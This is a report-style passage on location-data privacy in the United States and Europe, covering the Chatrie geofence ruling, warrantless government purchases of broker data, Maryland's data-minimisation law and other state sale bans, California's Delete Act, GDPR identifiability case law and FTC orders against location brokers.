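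Even the best of these rates leaves most people exposed, because one remaining listing is enough to find them. If someone has 12 listings and each has an independent 70% chance of being removed, the chance that all 12 are removed is about 1% (0.7¹²).

There are also far more than 13 sites. Ron Zayas, who runs a data-removal company, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that there are around 5,000, and the newspaper reports that listings can reappear after deletion. Zayas benefits if people think removing their data is too big a job to do alone, but the Consumer Reports results support his general point. Daniel's Law may get better results because ignoring a request is expensive, but nobody has published a comparable test of requests made under it.

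Removal can still help against someone who gives up after checking a few sites. Officials can also take their addresses off their own pages, which costs nothing and would have removed the easiest way to find Hortman and Hoffman.

People fleeing abuse are safer if they keep a new address out of the records in the first place. Most American states run address confidentiality programmes, which give people a substitute address to use with government offices and forward their post. The programmes work best for people who join before or soon after they move. They can't protect someone who gives their real address to a shop or delivery service that later sells it.

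## Chatrie v. United States and the purchase of location data

The Fourth Amendment binds American police and federal agencies, but not private buyers. It protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects, against unreasonable searches and seizures" (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carry out a search when they obtain someone's phone-location records from Google, even if the records cover only two hours. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker without a warrant.

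### What counts as a search

Officers generally need a warrant from a judge or magistrate to carry out a search, except in an emergency. To get one, they must show probable cause, which means a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. The warrant must also describe the place and what the officers are looking for. This requirement, called particularity, stops them from looking through whatever they like. Officers don't have to meet either requirement for something that is not a search.

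Courts originally decided whether a search had occurred by looking for a physical intrusion on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a wiretapping case, the U.S. Supreme Court recognised another kind of search, in which officers intrude on something that a person tries to keep private and that society accepts as private. The Court later ruled under this test that officers had searched a house when they used a thermal imager to detect heat coming from it.

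### The third-party doctrine and Carpenter

Two rulings from the 1970s left a large gap in this protection. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned a bank's copies of a customer's cheques and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the numbers a man had dialled on his landline. In both cases the Court reasoned that the customer had voluntarily given the information to a company and had taken the risk that the company would pass it to the police. Under this third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to others. Applied strictly, the doctrine would cover almost everything a phone sends to a company.

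The Court made its first exception for phone location in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had used a court order, but no warrant, to obtain records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used over 127 days. According to Resch, in *Surveillance for Sale*, the order required only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an investigation, a lower standard than probable cause.

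Five of the nine justices decided that obtaining seven days of tower records was a search, and they gave two reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine. Tower records reveal far more about a person's life than cheques or dialled numbers. People also don't really choose to share them, because phones create them automatically and few people can manage without a phone. The Court called its decision narrow, left the older rulings in place, and did not decide whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

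### The robbery and Google's three steps

On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door and seemed to be talking on a phone. The police had no suspect, so in June they applied for a geofence warrant, which makes a company hand over data about the phones it recorded inside a chosen area. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court.

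The police drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union. They then followed a procedure that Google had developed with law enforcement.

| Step | What Google provided | Area | Period | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations without names | Inside the circle | 1 hour | 19 |
| 2 | More locations without names | Inside and outside the circle | 2 hours | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | Not applicable | Not applicable | 3 |

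The circle covered about seven hectares, less than a quarter of the smallest tower sector mentioned in *Carpenter*, so tower records could not have shown who was inside it. Google's records showed that Okello Chatrie, one of the three people the company named, had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it.

The warrant gave the officers almost no guidance on whom to examine more closely, stating only that they would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the data with what they knew about the crime. The officers first asked for the additional data and account details of all 19 users, and shortened the list only because Google insisted. The data for the remaining nine still showed three people travelling to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

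Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the data. The judge found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. Courts often exclude evidence from an illegal search, but the judge admitted the data under an exception for officers who rely on a warrant in good faith. Chatrie pleaded guilty and appealed, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). A divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, decided that there had been no search. The full court then split seven to seven on that question and upheld the trial court's decision in a single sentence.

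### Why two hours of data were enough

Six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote for five of them, found Google's Location History more revealing than the cell-tower records in *Carpenter*. It logged a phone's position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter's phone. Users could also look up their own past trips, so they had good reason to regard the records as theirs, much like emails or photographs stored with Google.

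The government mainly argued that obtaining two hours of someone's movements reveals too little to count as a search. It relied on a 1983 case in which police had followed a car using a radio beeper. Kagan replied that even one visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that the beeper had only helped officers follow a car on public roads. Google's database also let officers decide after the event which two hours to request, so the short period did little to limit their power because they could pick exactly the hours that mattered.

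Kagan also thought a time limit would be hard to apply. If officers could get six hours of data without a warrant, they might ask for 6 am to noon and then for another six hours from 12:30. The government conceded that following someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said this didn't matter because Chatrie had not gone home. The concession was damaging because officers can't know where a phone has been until they have the data.

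The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location. Users had to switch Location History on, and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan answered that Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not say in the prompt how often it would record their location or that the police might obtain the records. She added that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, so the government's approach would leave very little protected.

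### Gorsuch's different route and the dissents

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but rejected the *Katz* test, which he considers too vague and without basis in the Constitution. He would instead ask whether the police had looked through something that belonged to Chatrie. Google's terms referred to the data as the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch therefore treated the data as Chatrie's property, even though Google stored it.

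Justice Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett joined in part. He argued that *Carpenter* had depended on a long period of tracking, on records of movements everywhere, and on users having no practical choice. In this case, the police had obtained two hours of data from an optional service, using a circle centred on a public business. Barrett wrote in a short separate dissent that she did not dispute *Carpenter*, but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements to Google.

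Alito was right that the majority left the limits of its rule unclear. Like location data, card payments can reveal donations, clinic visits and nights out, and living without a bank card is difficult. Yet *Miller* lets police obtain bank records without a warrant. Alito's argument about choice is less convincing. Google told users that it could share their information with law enforcement, but not in the prompt that persuaded them to switch the feature on.

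Alito also complained that the ruling would change nothing for Chatrie and concerned an obsolete procedure. He is probably right about Chatrie, because the good-faith exception will almost certainly keep the evidence in the case. Google moved Location History onto users' phones in 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received these warrants, but Google was the only company known to have responded. UNC School of Government notes that many other apps, including the Starbucks app, still collect location data, and that police would now normally need a warrant to demand it.

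### Can a geofence warrant be valid?

The justices left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant met the probable cause and particularity requirements at each step. The answer may depend on what the court thinks the police were searching. The government argues that the police had probable cause to believe Google held information that would help solve the crime, which is easy to accept because the robber seemed to be using a phone.

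The case for the warrant is much weaker if each user's records count as a separate place to search. Even if the robber was one of the 19 users, each had only about a 5% (1/19) chance of being the robber before officers looked at their movements. The police could reply that the others might have been accomplices or witnesses, whose records could also help, but that reasoning would justify searching almost anyone near a crime.

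Chatrie compares the first step to a general warrant, which let British officials search people without particular grounds for suspicion. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled at least the second and third steps unconstitutional because the officers could choose whom to follow and identify without returning to a magistrate.

In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) supports the government and argues that the first step was valid because it was sufficiently limited in time and space, but even he considers the second step's validity unclear. One possible compromise would let police obtain the nameless records from inside the circle but require a magistrate's approval before they follow anyone beyond it or learn a name.

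The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional. That ruling still stands, and judges there are refusing to sign such warrants, according to Kerr's 2 December post for Reason, *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026). The Fourth Circuit has scheduled its hearing on Chatrie's warrant for 9 December. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the court to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. Kerr expects the Fourth Circuit to disagree with the Fifth, which could send the question back to the Supreme Court.

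Courts also disagree about other searches that start without a suspect. In a reverse keyword search, for example, police ask a company who searched for certain words. Colorado's supreme court ruled in 2023 that this requires a warrant, and Pennsylvania's ruled in 2025 that it does not, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. The law firm expects defendants to use *Chatrie* to challenge such searches.

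### Buying what police would need a warrant to demand

The police in *Chatrie* made Google hand over its records. An agency that subscribes to a tool such as Webloc doesn't need to force anyone, because the company sells the data willingly. According to Resch, no court appears to have squarely decided whether buying location data is a search.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops phone companies and email providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process. It does not cover data brokers, which hardly existed when Congress wrote it. A company that may not sell its records directly to an agency can therefore sell them to a broker, which can then sell them to the agency. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, describes such data as "effectively laundered through a middleman".

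Agencies have used purchased location data heavily. The DHS inspector general found logs of more than 55,000 searches by Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and more than 16,000 by ICE, under contracts that ran in 2019 and 2020. One CBP employee had used the data to track coworkers, which no judge would have approved. Resch describes internal records showing that DHS's acting privacy officer temporarily halted every project that used Venntel's data because of unanswered legal and privacy questions.

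### The government's argument

Agencies argue that *Carpenter* applies only when the government forces a company to disclose records. Brokers sell their records willingly, and the Fourth Amendment does not stop private companies from collecting and selling data on their own initiative. On this view, an officer who buys data that an advertiser could also buy has not intruded on anyone's privacy.

Agencies and their suppliers have also argued that users agreed to share their locations and that the data contains no names. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which obtained a heavily redacted ICE legal memo, ICE distinguished the data it bought from the records in *Carpenter* because advertising IDs are not names or phone numbers.

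At a hearing in March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked FBI director Kash Patel to promise that the bureau would stop buying location data about Americans. Patel did not make that promise. He replied that the FBI buys commercially available information in ways it considers consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which includes the Stored Communications Act. His claim about the 1986 law is plausible because the law does not cover most brokers, but courts have yet to test his claim about the Constitution.

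### The critics' argument

Critics reply that paying for records does not make them less private. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, compares the practice to police without a warrant paying a landlord $100 for a spare key. His comparison fits if people keep some right to their location data after an app collects it, as tenants keep a right to privacy in a rented home. It fits less well if the data is simply the broker's business record, which is how the Court treated a bank's records in *Miller*. The dispute over purchases therefore depends partly on how much of the third-party doctrine survives.

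Critics also object that police can buy location data without a judge's approval. To get a warrant, an officer must explain why the search is justified and limit its scope. Without that requirement, an officer with a subscription to the data can search first and look for a reason later, and may search people whom nobody suspects of anything.

### What Chatrie implies for each side

*Chatrie* weakens several of the government's arguments. If two hours of Google's data reveal enough for obtaining them to count as a search, it is hard to argue that 12 months of movements reveal too little. The ruling also makes it harder to argue that someone gives up all protection by letting a weather app use their location. The lack of names in purchased data may not help the government much either, because the majority treated obtaining Google's first two batches of data as part of the search even though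 they had no names.

It is also doubtful that anyone could buy the same data. Babel Street claimed to serve only governments and their contractors, although Atlas's investigator got a trial fairly easily. A product mainly reserved for governments is not much like information that any member of the public can see.

But other parts of the ruling could help the government. Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location information, and an agency that buys it makes no demand. People also used Location History as a personal record of their travels, whereas hardly anyone has seen the file a data broker has on them. Gorsuch's reasoning would be harder to apply because he relied on Google's agreement with Chatrie, and most people have no agreement with a broker.

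ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Court did not settle when someone has "truly shared" data or what kind of consent is enough for a company to sell it. If an app clearly told users that it would sell their locations to the police, the government could more reasonably argue that they had accepted the risk. One of Gravy's suppliers did not tell users this on the "Let's get you some cash" screen it used.

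The ruling probably helps the critics more. Most of Kagan's reasons concern what location records reveal and how little choice people have about creating them, and those reasons apply whether an agency demands the records or buys them. Still, a lower court could limit the decision to cases where the government forces a company to hand over data, and the opinion does not clearly rule out that reading.

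A suitable case may take years to reach a judge. The published terms of Locate X, Babel Street's location tool, prohibit customers from using its data as the basis for a warrant or other legal process. As with Webloc, officers may use the tool only for early leads and build the case on other evidence, so the defendant never gets to challenge the original search. This practice is called parallel construction.

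This can also hide evidence that would help the defendant. Prosecutors must disclose important evidence in a defendant's favour, such as a record that places their phone miles from the crime, but may not know that the police have such a record. Resch advises defence lawyers to ask about brokers and their products by name, because a general question about surveillance may not reveal them.

### Attempts to close the gap in Congress

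Congress could require a warrant for purchases without waiting for the courts. According to Resch, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from paying brokers for data about Americans that they could otherwise get only through legal process. The House passed the bill in 2024 with support from both parties, but that Congress ended without a Senate vote on it. If Congress passed the same rule now, it would probably apply more broadly because of *Chatrie*, which made clear that police generally need a warrant to demand even a few hours of phone-location data.

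Supporters tried again in 2026. In February, a group of House members wrote to DHS about ICE's contracts with Penlink, and in March, 72 members of Congress requested an investigation of warrantless purchases. Neither action could stop agencies from buying data. Also in March, two senators and two representatives, split evenly between the two parties, introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would require federal agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' data from brokers.

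Reformers hoped to attach such a rule to the renewal of Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The White House and congressional leaders wanted to renew it without a warrant requirement. Congress failed to agree, and the law lapsed on 12 June 2026 with no new limit on purchases. A court had already approved collection under Section 702 for the year, so it can probably continue until about March 2027, which reduced the pressure of the lapse on both sides. By the summer Congress had enacted neither the 2024 bill's rule nor the broader 2026 proposal.

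Montana has gone further than Congress. In May 2025 it became the first state to bar its own agencies from buying precise location data and other sensitive information without a court-issued warrant or investigative subpoena. The law does not bind the FBI or ICE, even when their officers work in Montana.

### Private buyers

The Fourth Amendment restricts governments, not private people or companies. ZwillGen notes that *Chatrie* does not directly restrict companies that hold location data, including Google. The amendment generally covers a private search only if it is done on the government's behalf, as when Google searched its records for the police.

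The police would now generally need a warrant to make an app company hand over Ana's movements. The Fourth Amendment would not apply if a former partner bought the same records from a broker, and it did not apply to the Catholic group that bought dating-app data to identify priests. A warrant requirement for government purchases would not have stopped that group either, so protection against private buyers has to come from other laws.

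## Data minimisation in law

Laws that restrict what companies do with personal data follow two main designs. Under notice and consent, a company may do almost anything it has disclosed, as long as the person agrees. Under data minimisation, the law limits what a company may collect or sell, even if the person consents. Most American state privacy laws have relied on consent for sensitive data such as precise location. Maryland was the first state to add strict minimisation rules to the model most of these laws share, according to Byte Back's *Maryland Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (2024).

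A rule can apply before a company collects data, between collection and sale, or after copies have spread. The later it applies, the harder it is to enforce, because someone has to find every copy first.

### Why consent does little for data that changes hands

Consent works best when a person deals directly with one company. Gundersen, the Norwegian journalist, had to use his legal rights to learn that his data had reached Venntel, so he can hardly have given informed consent to the transfer. Informed consent is even less realistic in an advertising auction, because one bid request can go to hundreds of companies.

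The American phone companies AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint, for example, used to sell access to their customers' locations to intermediaries, which resold it to dozens of other firms. The phone companies mostly relied on the last firm in the chain to obtain the customer's consent, even though that firm profited from the search. One such firm ran a location service for prisons and police, and a Missouri sheriff used it to track people without valid legal orders.

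Withdrawing consent doesn't retrieve data that has already been sold. If Ana switches off location access for her weather app, the app stops recording her location, but every broker that bought the earlier records still has them. Ana also can't consent on behalf of the friends who run with her on Sundays. Nobody asked for their consent, but the records of her runs reveal something about them too.

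The main argument for consent is that it lets people make their own choices. Someone may want to share their location with a traffic study or sell it for a discount, and a ban on sales stops them. But a discount is worth most to people with little money, so EFF opposes letting companies charge more to customers who protect their privacy. The freedom to sell also means less when the seller can't know who the final buyer will be.

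### Maryland's "strictly necessary" rule

Maryland's law took effect on 1 October 2025 and applies to the handling of data from 1 April 2026, according to CCIA's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024). The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024) limits a company's collection of ordinary personal data to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product or service that the person requested. A company may collect, use or share sensitive data, which includes precise location, health data and religious beliefs, only when "strictly necessary". The law also bans the sale of sensitive data outright.

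Lawmakers removed a reference to consent from the sensitive-data rule before they passed the bill, so agreeing to a pop-up does not make unnecessary collection legal. The law still requires consent elsewhere, for example when a company wants to use personal data for a purpose incompatible with the ones it disclosed. It does not accept broad terms of use as consent, or agreement obtained through dark patterns (designs that manipulate people into a choice).

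Suppose Ana lives in Maryland and asks a weather app for a forecast. The app needs her rough location when she opens it, but not her position to within a few metres or a record of her movements overnight. It also doesn't need to give her location to an advertising company's SDK. The fact that advertising pays for the forecast would be a weak defence, because the legal test is what the service needs, regardless of the company's business model. For ordinary data, the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland* ties the "reasonably necessary" standard to what a reasonable consumer would expect.

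If companies obey the data minimisation rule, their apps never record unnecessary data, so that data can't reach a broker, a police force or a stalker.

### What the Maryland law leaves out

Maryland law treats location data as precise if the technology can place someone within a radius of 1,750 feet (533 metres), a circle of about 0.9 square kilometres. This definition is fairly broad, but it does not cover all data that can single someone out. Farzanehfar and colleagues found that four points, each giving only an area of about a square kilometre, were enough to single out 98% of a million people. A seller could therefore blur its coordinates slightly more than the limit and still sell data that distinguishes almost everyone.

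A 2026 amendment partly closes this gap by extending the definition of sensitive data to information that a company infers. A broker that used blurred records to work out Ana's home would presumably be creating sensitive data. If it sold the blurred records and left the inference to the buyer, it might still escape the ban.

The law also excludes publicly available information, which generally includes property records, so it would do little about people-search sites that copy addresses from them. It covers only companies that handled the data of at least 35,000 Maryland consumers in the previous year, or at least 10,000 if they made more than a fifth of their revenue from selling personal data. It does not protect people acting as employees, so Ana could not use it against the hospital over her shift records.

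The definition of a sale also excludes disclosures that the consumer directs the company to make, and transfers of data as part of a merger or bankruptcy. Companies may try to present a tap on "share my location" as a direction to disclose the data, which would bring back the weaknesses of consent.

### Selling data to immigration agencies

Since 1 July 2026, the Maryland General Assembly's *Data Privacy Act* (2026) has also barred companies from knowingly selling any personal data about Maryland consumers to certain government bodies. The ban covers any federal, state or local body that, in the previous six months, has carried out civil immigration enforcement or supported it with staff or material resources. A local police force that lent officers to ICE could therefore be unable to buy such data for six months.

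Maryland's HB 711 originally banned sales to buyers who wanted the data for immigration enforcement. The Maryland General Assembly's *Amendments to HB 711* changed the test from the buyer's purpose to the buyer's recent activities. The new test is easier to apply because a broker can find out whether a customer is ICE, but can't see what an officer will do with a search. However, a broker could sell non-sensitive data to a non-government reseller and claim not to know who received it next.

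While the bill was under discussion, Abrams (2026) wrote *Letter of Concern* on behalf of the state attorney general's consumer division, supporting the bill's aim but expressing reservations about its mechanism.

The amendments also limit the exception that lets companies answer subpoenas. The exception no longer applies if the requesting body has recently taken part in immigration enforcement, and the company would need to see a court warrant that describes the data. This change is significant because ICE can issue some subpoenas itself, without a judge. It may lead to a constitutional dispute over whether a state can stop a company from answering a federal agency. The law still lets companies comply with federal law, and ICE could cite that provision.

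### The complaint against seven companies

In August 2026 Georgetown University's Technology Law Clinic filed a complaint with Maryland's attorney general on behalf of the immigrant-rights group We Are CASA and 11 other organisations. CBS News' *Coalition alleges companies are violating Maryland's new data privacy law* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses seven companies of breaking the state's privacy law. Joffe-Block (2026), in *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*, names Penlink, Thomson Reuters, Motorola, Insight LPR, LexisNexis and Flock Safety. The complaint alleges that Penlink sells phone locations through Webloc and that the other five sell car locations from number-plate cameras. It also names ThunderCat Technology, which has a contract to supply ICE's investigators with data on taxpayer identification numbers.

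Thomson Reuters replied that it was confident it complied with the law. It says on its website that its number-plate product can't track vehicles in real time and only gives access to images collected at random. That would be a weak defence, because Maryland's definition of precise location doesn't require the data to be live, and the 2026 amendments explicitly added vehicles to the definition. A better argument might be that a number plate on a public road is publicly available information. That would depend on whether driving past a camera counts as making one's location available to the general public.

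Penlink called the allegations false and denied processing or selling Marylanders' precise location data. It later asked the groups to withdraw the complaint against it. It did not answer Joffe-Block's questions about Baltimore County police's Webloc contract.

Penlink could have removed Marylanders from its data, but it is hard to see how without using location. The law protects the state's residents wherever they travel, and Webloc's records contain advertising IDs, not addresses. To identify residents' devices, a company would normally have to check where each device is overnight. It could instead delete every record made inside Maryland, but that would miss residents travelling elsewhere and leave Baltimore County with a tool that showed almost nothing within the county.

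The companies might also rely on an exception for cooperating with police. It applies when a company reasonably believes that particular conduct may be illegal, for instance when it notices fraud. A subscription that lets officers search millions of phones does not fit that description well.

These are still allegations, and the attorney general's office declined to comment on the complaint. Only the state can act on it, since the law gives consumers no clear right to sue. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for repeated ones. X-Mode paid app makers three cents a month per user, so even a tiny chance of a $10,000 penalty for each person would make such a sale unprofitable. Whether the state has enough staff to bring cases therefore probably matters more than the size of the fine.

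### Four other states and their sale bans

Connecticut, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia have also banned the sale of precise location data. EFF compared the five laws in August 2026 and found that they differ mainly in what they require before a sale.

| State | Limits on collection and use | When protection starts |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Only what the requested service strictly needs | Before collection |
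| Connecticut | Consent, and reasonably necessary for the company's purposes | Before collection, if the person refuses |
| New Jersey | Consent | Before collection, if the person refuses |
| Virginia | Only for collection from known children | Before sale, for most people |
| Oregon | None beyond the sale ban | Before sale |

Connecticut's necessity rule is weaker than Maryland's because it depends on the company's purposes. A company whose purpose is to build profiles of people's movements can argue that it needs data on all of them. Connecticut's sale ban may cover more than sales, because the state's 2026 act also restricts sharing, transferring and giving access to precise location data, according to Proskauer. That wording fits tools such as Webloc, whose customers pay for access to a search system.

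New Jersey has the heaviest penalties. Lawmakers introduced its bill on 28 June 2026 and the governor signed it two days later. A broker can owe $50,000 for each sensitive record it sells, according to WilmerHale's *New Jersey Enacts Law Establishing Data Broker Registration Regime* (2026). X-Mode would have paid app makers the same amount for about 1.7 million users in a month. The law bans virtually any seller from selling sensitive data, even if the person it describes has consented, according to ZwillGen (2026). The ban covers every kind of sensitive data, as Maryland's does, while the other three states ban the sale of only some kinds, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bans the Sale of Sensitive Data, Creates Data Broker Registry* (2026).

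Proskauer reports that Oregon's ban on selling location data, which began on 1 January 2026, uses the same 1,750-foot radius as Maryland's, and that Virginia's ban replaced an earlier rule based on consent. A sale ban removes much of the reason to collect location data, but the collector may still hold years of it, which hackers could steal or police could demand with a warrant.

None of the five laws expressly lets people sue over their location data. EFF considers this a major gap because no agency has the staff or budget to investigate every violation, and enforcement priorities change between administrations. The Atlas lawsuits under Daniel's Law support EFF's view, but they also show that private suits can attract investors and constitutional challenges.

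Congress could also override these laws. In June 2026, Maryland's attorney general and 17 other state officials and agencies opposed the SECURE Data Act, a federal bill that would replace Maryland's protections with ones they consider weaker (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Opposes Federal Legislation That Would Weaken State Privacy Protections*, 2026).

### California's single deletion request

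California's Delete Act of 2023 lets residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker through a state website called DROP. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check the system at least every 45 days and delete the data of anyone who has asked. They must also delete new data about that person as it arrives, which addresses listings that reappear after removal.

A single request that covers every registered broker is much better than writing to hundreds of companies, but it removes data only after the data has spread. A broker can keep selling a record until it processes the request. The request does not reach brokers that have illegally failed to register, or a police force or private buyer that already has a copy. Information from public records is largely exempt, so a home address may remain available.

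Brokers also have to match a deletion request to their records. A company that has only Ana's advertising ID can't find her records by name, so DROP also lets people submit advertising IDs. If she reset her ID last year and submits only the new one, the broker may keep the older part of her trace unless it has linked the two IDs.

StateScoop's *Connecticut enacts data privacy updates, new law inspired by California's Delete Act* reports that Connecticut has decided to build a similar system. From January 2027, brokers must be registered to sell data in Connecticut that is covered by the state's rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time’s the Charm*.

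### The European rules on necessity and purpose

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers most companies that handle the personal data of people in the EU, including foreign companies that monitor their behaviour. Its minimisation principle requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Its purpose-limitation principle requires companies to have specific, stated purposes when they collect the data.

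A company also needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's rights. Even with consent, the other principles still apply. In a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that minimisation prevents a social network from using all the personal data it holds to advertise without limiting how long it uses the data or which types it uses.

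The GDPR and Connecticut's law tie the amount of data a company may collect to the company's purpose, while Maryland's law ties it to the service the person asked for. If a weather app states that it collects location data to sell to advertisers, and someone validly agrees, the GDPR limits the data to what that purpose requires, whereas Maryland's rule limits it to what the forecast requires.

A large trade in Europeans' locations has continued under the GDPR, even though the regulation applies before data is collected and its purpose rule should stop data from moving from a weather app to a spy agency. The free sample that included phones at German military sites dates from 2024, six years after the regulation took effect. The rules apply to each company in the chain, but regulators usually learn of a sale only when a journalist or customer reveals it.

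### When is a person "identifiable"?

The GDPR applies only to information about an identified or identifiable person. Under its preamble, courts should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, including singling them out, and take account of cost, time and available technology. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court of Justice ruled that identification is not reasonably likely if it is illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

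Cheap re-identification weakens any claim that location traces fall outside the law. The legal test depends on current technology, so the status of the same data can change as technology improves. After Krumm's experiment in 2007, a broker could still have argued that finding a name was rarely worth the effort. The Swiss agents did it for a few dollars a name, which is hard to call a disproportionate effort for a company, let alone a government.

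How easily people can be identified depends on the data set as well as the cost. The attempt to identify people in Google's protected search data was affordable but matched very few of them, whereas exact coordinates with an advertising ID are much more revealing.

The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Calls on Congress to Close Loophole* describes a letter in which US state attorneys general asked Congress to restrict federal purchases of data. They argued that older privacy laws do not account for AI tools that can rapidly re-identify pseudonymised data.

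### Coded data in the hands of someone else

A more recent case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned people who had lost money when a Spanish bank failed. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected their comments, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The agency had not told them that Deloitte would receive their comments.

In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. It may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The case concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had pseudonymised and sent to Deloitte. The Board could still identify the people who wrote them, and it had to judge its duty to inform them from its own position, not Deloitte's.

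Brokers may cite this ruling to argue that a buyer with only advertising IDs does not hold personal data. The comparison is poor because Deloitte needed the agency's key to link codes to names, whereas a location trace itself contains clues to a person's identity, such as where they sleep and work. An earlier ruling, from 2023, on vehicle identification numbers also makes the argument harder for sellers. The Court decided that a number can be personal data for a company that passes it on if the recipient can link it to a person.

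In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that data would not become personal for one company merely because a later recipient could identify the people in it. The EU's data-protection authorities urged lawmakers in February 2026 not to adopt the change. The change would suit an advertising chain in which each company passes on codes and leaves the identification to a later company.

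### Consent pop-ups and the IAB Europe case

Many European websites and apps show consent pop-ups that follow a standard from IAB Europe, an advertising industry body. The standard turns a person's choices into a string of characters, which goes to the companies in the auction. Belgium's data-protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 in 2022 over this system.

The Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the string is personal data when companies can link it to data such as an internet address. It also ruled that IAB Europe could share legal responsibility for the strings even if it had no direct access to them, because it set the rules for how members used them. That responsibility did not automatically extend to what advertisers later did with people's data. A Brussels court confirmed the fine in May 2025.

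The ruling lets regulators pursue one organisation instead of thousands, and changing a shared standard could affect data before it leaves the phone. But the ruling deals mainly with how companies record consent, and people still could not learn from an accurate consent string who ends up with their location.

### Police and intelligence agencies

When police or prosecutors handle data to prevent, investigate or punish crimes, a 2016 EU directive applies instead of the GDPR. The directive requires data to be "not excessive" for its purpose. This gives officers more room than the GDPR, which limits data to what is necessary. National security falls outside EU law, so a Hungarian intelligence officer who uses Webloc is subject to Hungarian law.

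These gaps protect the agency that uses the data, but they don't automatically protect the company that supplies it. A broker that collects phone locations in Europe still needs a legal basis under the GDPR, even if its customer is an intelligence service. Maryland's law similarly exempts government agencies but regulates the companies that sell to them, so a police force does not break it by buying data.

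Data minimisation rules can cut off the supply of data that agencies could otherwise buy. But they depend on regulators being willing to investigate their own government's suppliers. Agency secrecy makes this difficult, because a regulator may not even be able to confirm that a contract exists.

### Federal orders against location brokers and General Motors

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can impose an order that lasts for years and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks it.

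| Company | Final order | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| X-Mode | April 2024 | No sale of data about sensitive places |
| InMarket | May 2024 | No sale of precise location data |
| Gravy Analytics and Venntel | January 2025 | No sale or use of data about sensitive places, with exceptions |
| Mobilewalla | January 2025 | No use of auction data for other purposes |
| General Motors | January 2026 | Five-year ban on giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies |

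The exceptions for Gravy and Venntel allow some national-security and law-enforcement uses, even though sales to government agencies were Venntel's main business. Several of the orders focus on places such as clinics and churches, so they have the same weakness as Penlink's filter. The Mobilewalla order is stricter in one respect, because it bars the company from accumulating data from the auctions it joins.

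The FTC alleged that General Motors had collected drivers' precise locations, sometimes as often as every three seconds, and sold data about their driving to consumer reporting agencies. Insurers used these agencies' reports when setting prices. Many drivers had signed up through a confusing process for a feature that was supposed to improve their driving. Apart from the five-year ban, the order relies mainly on consent and requires the company to get drivers' clear agreement before it collects most data from their cars.

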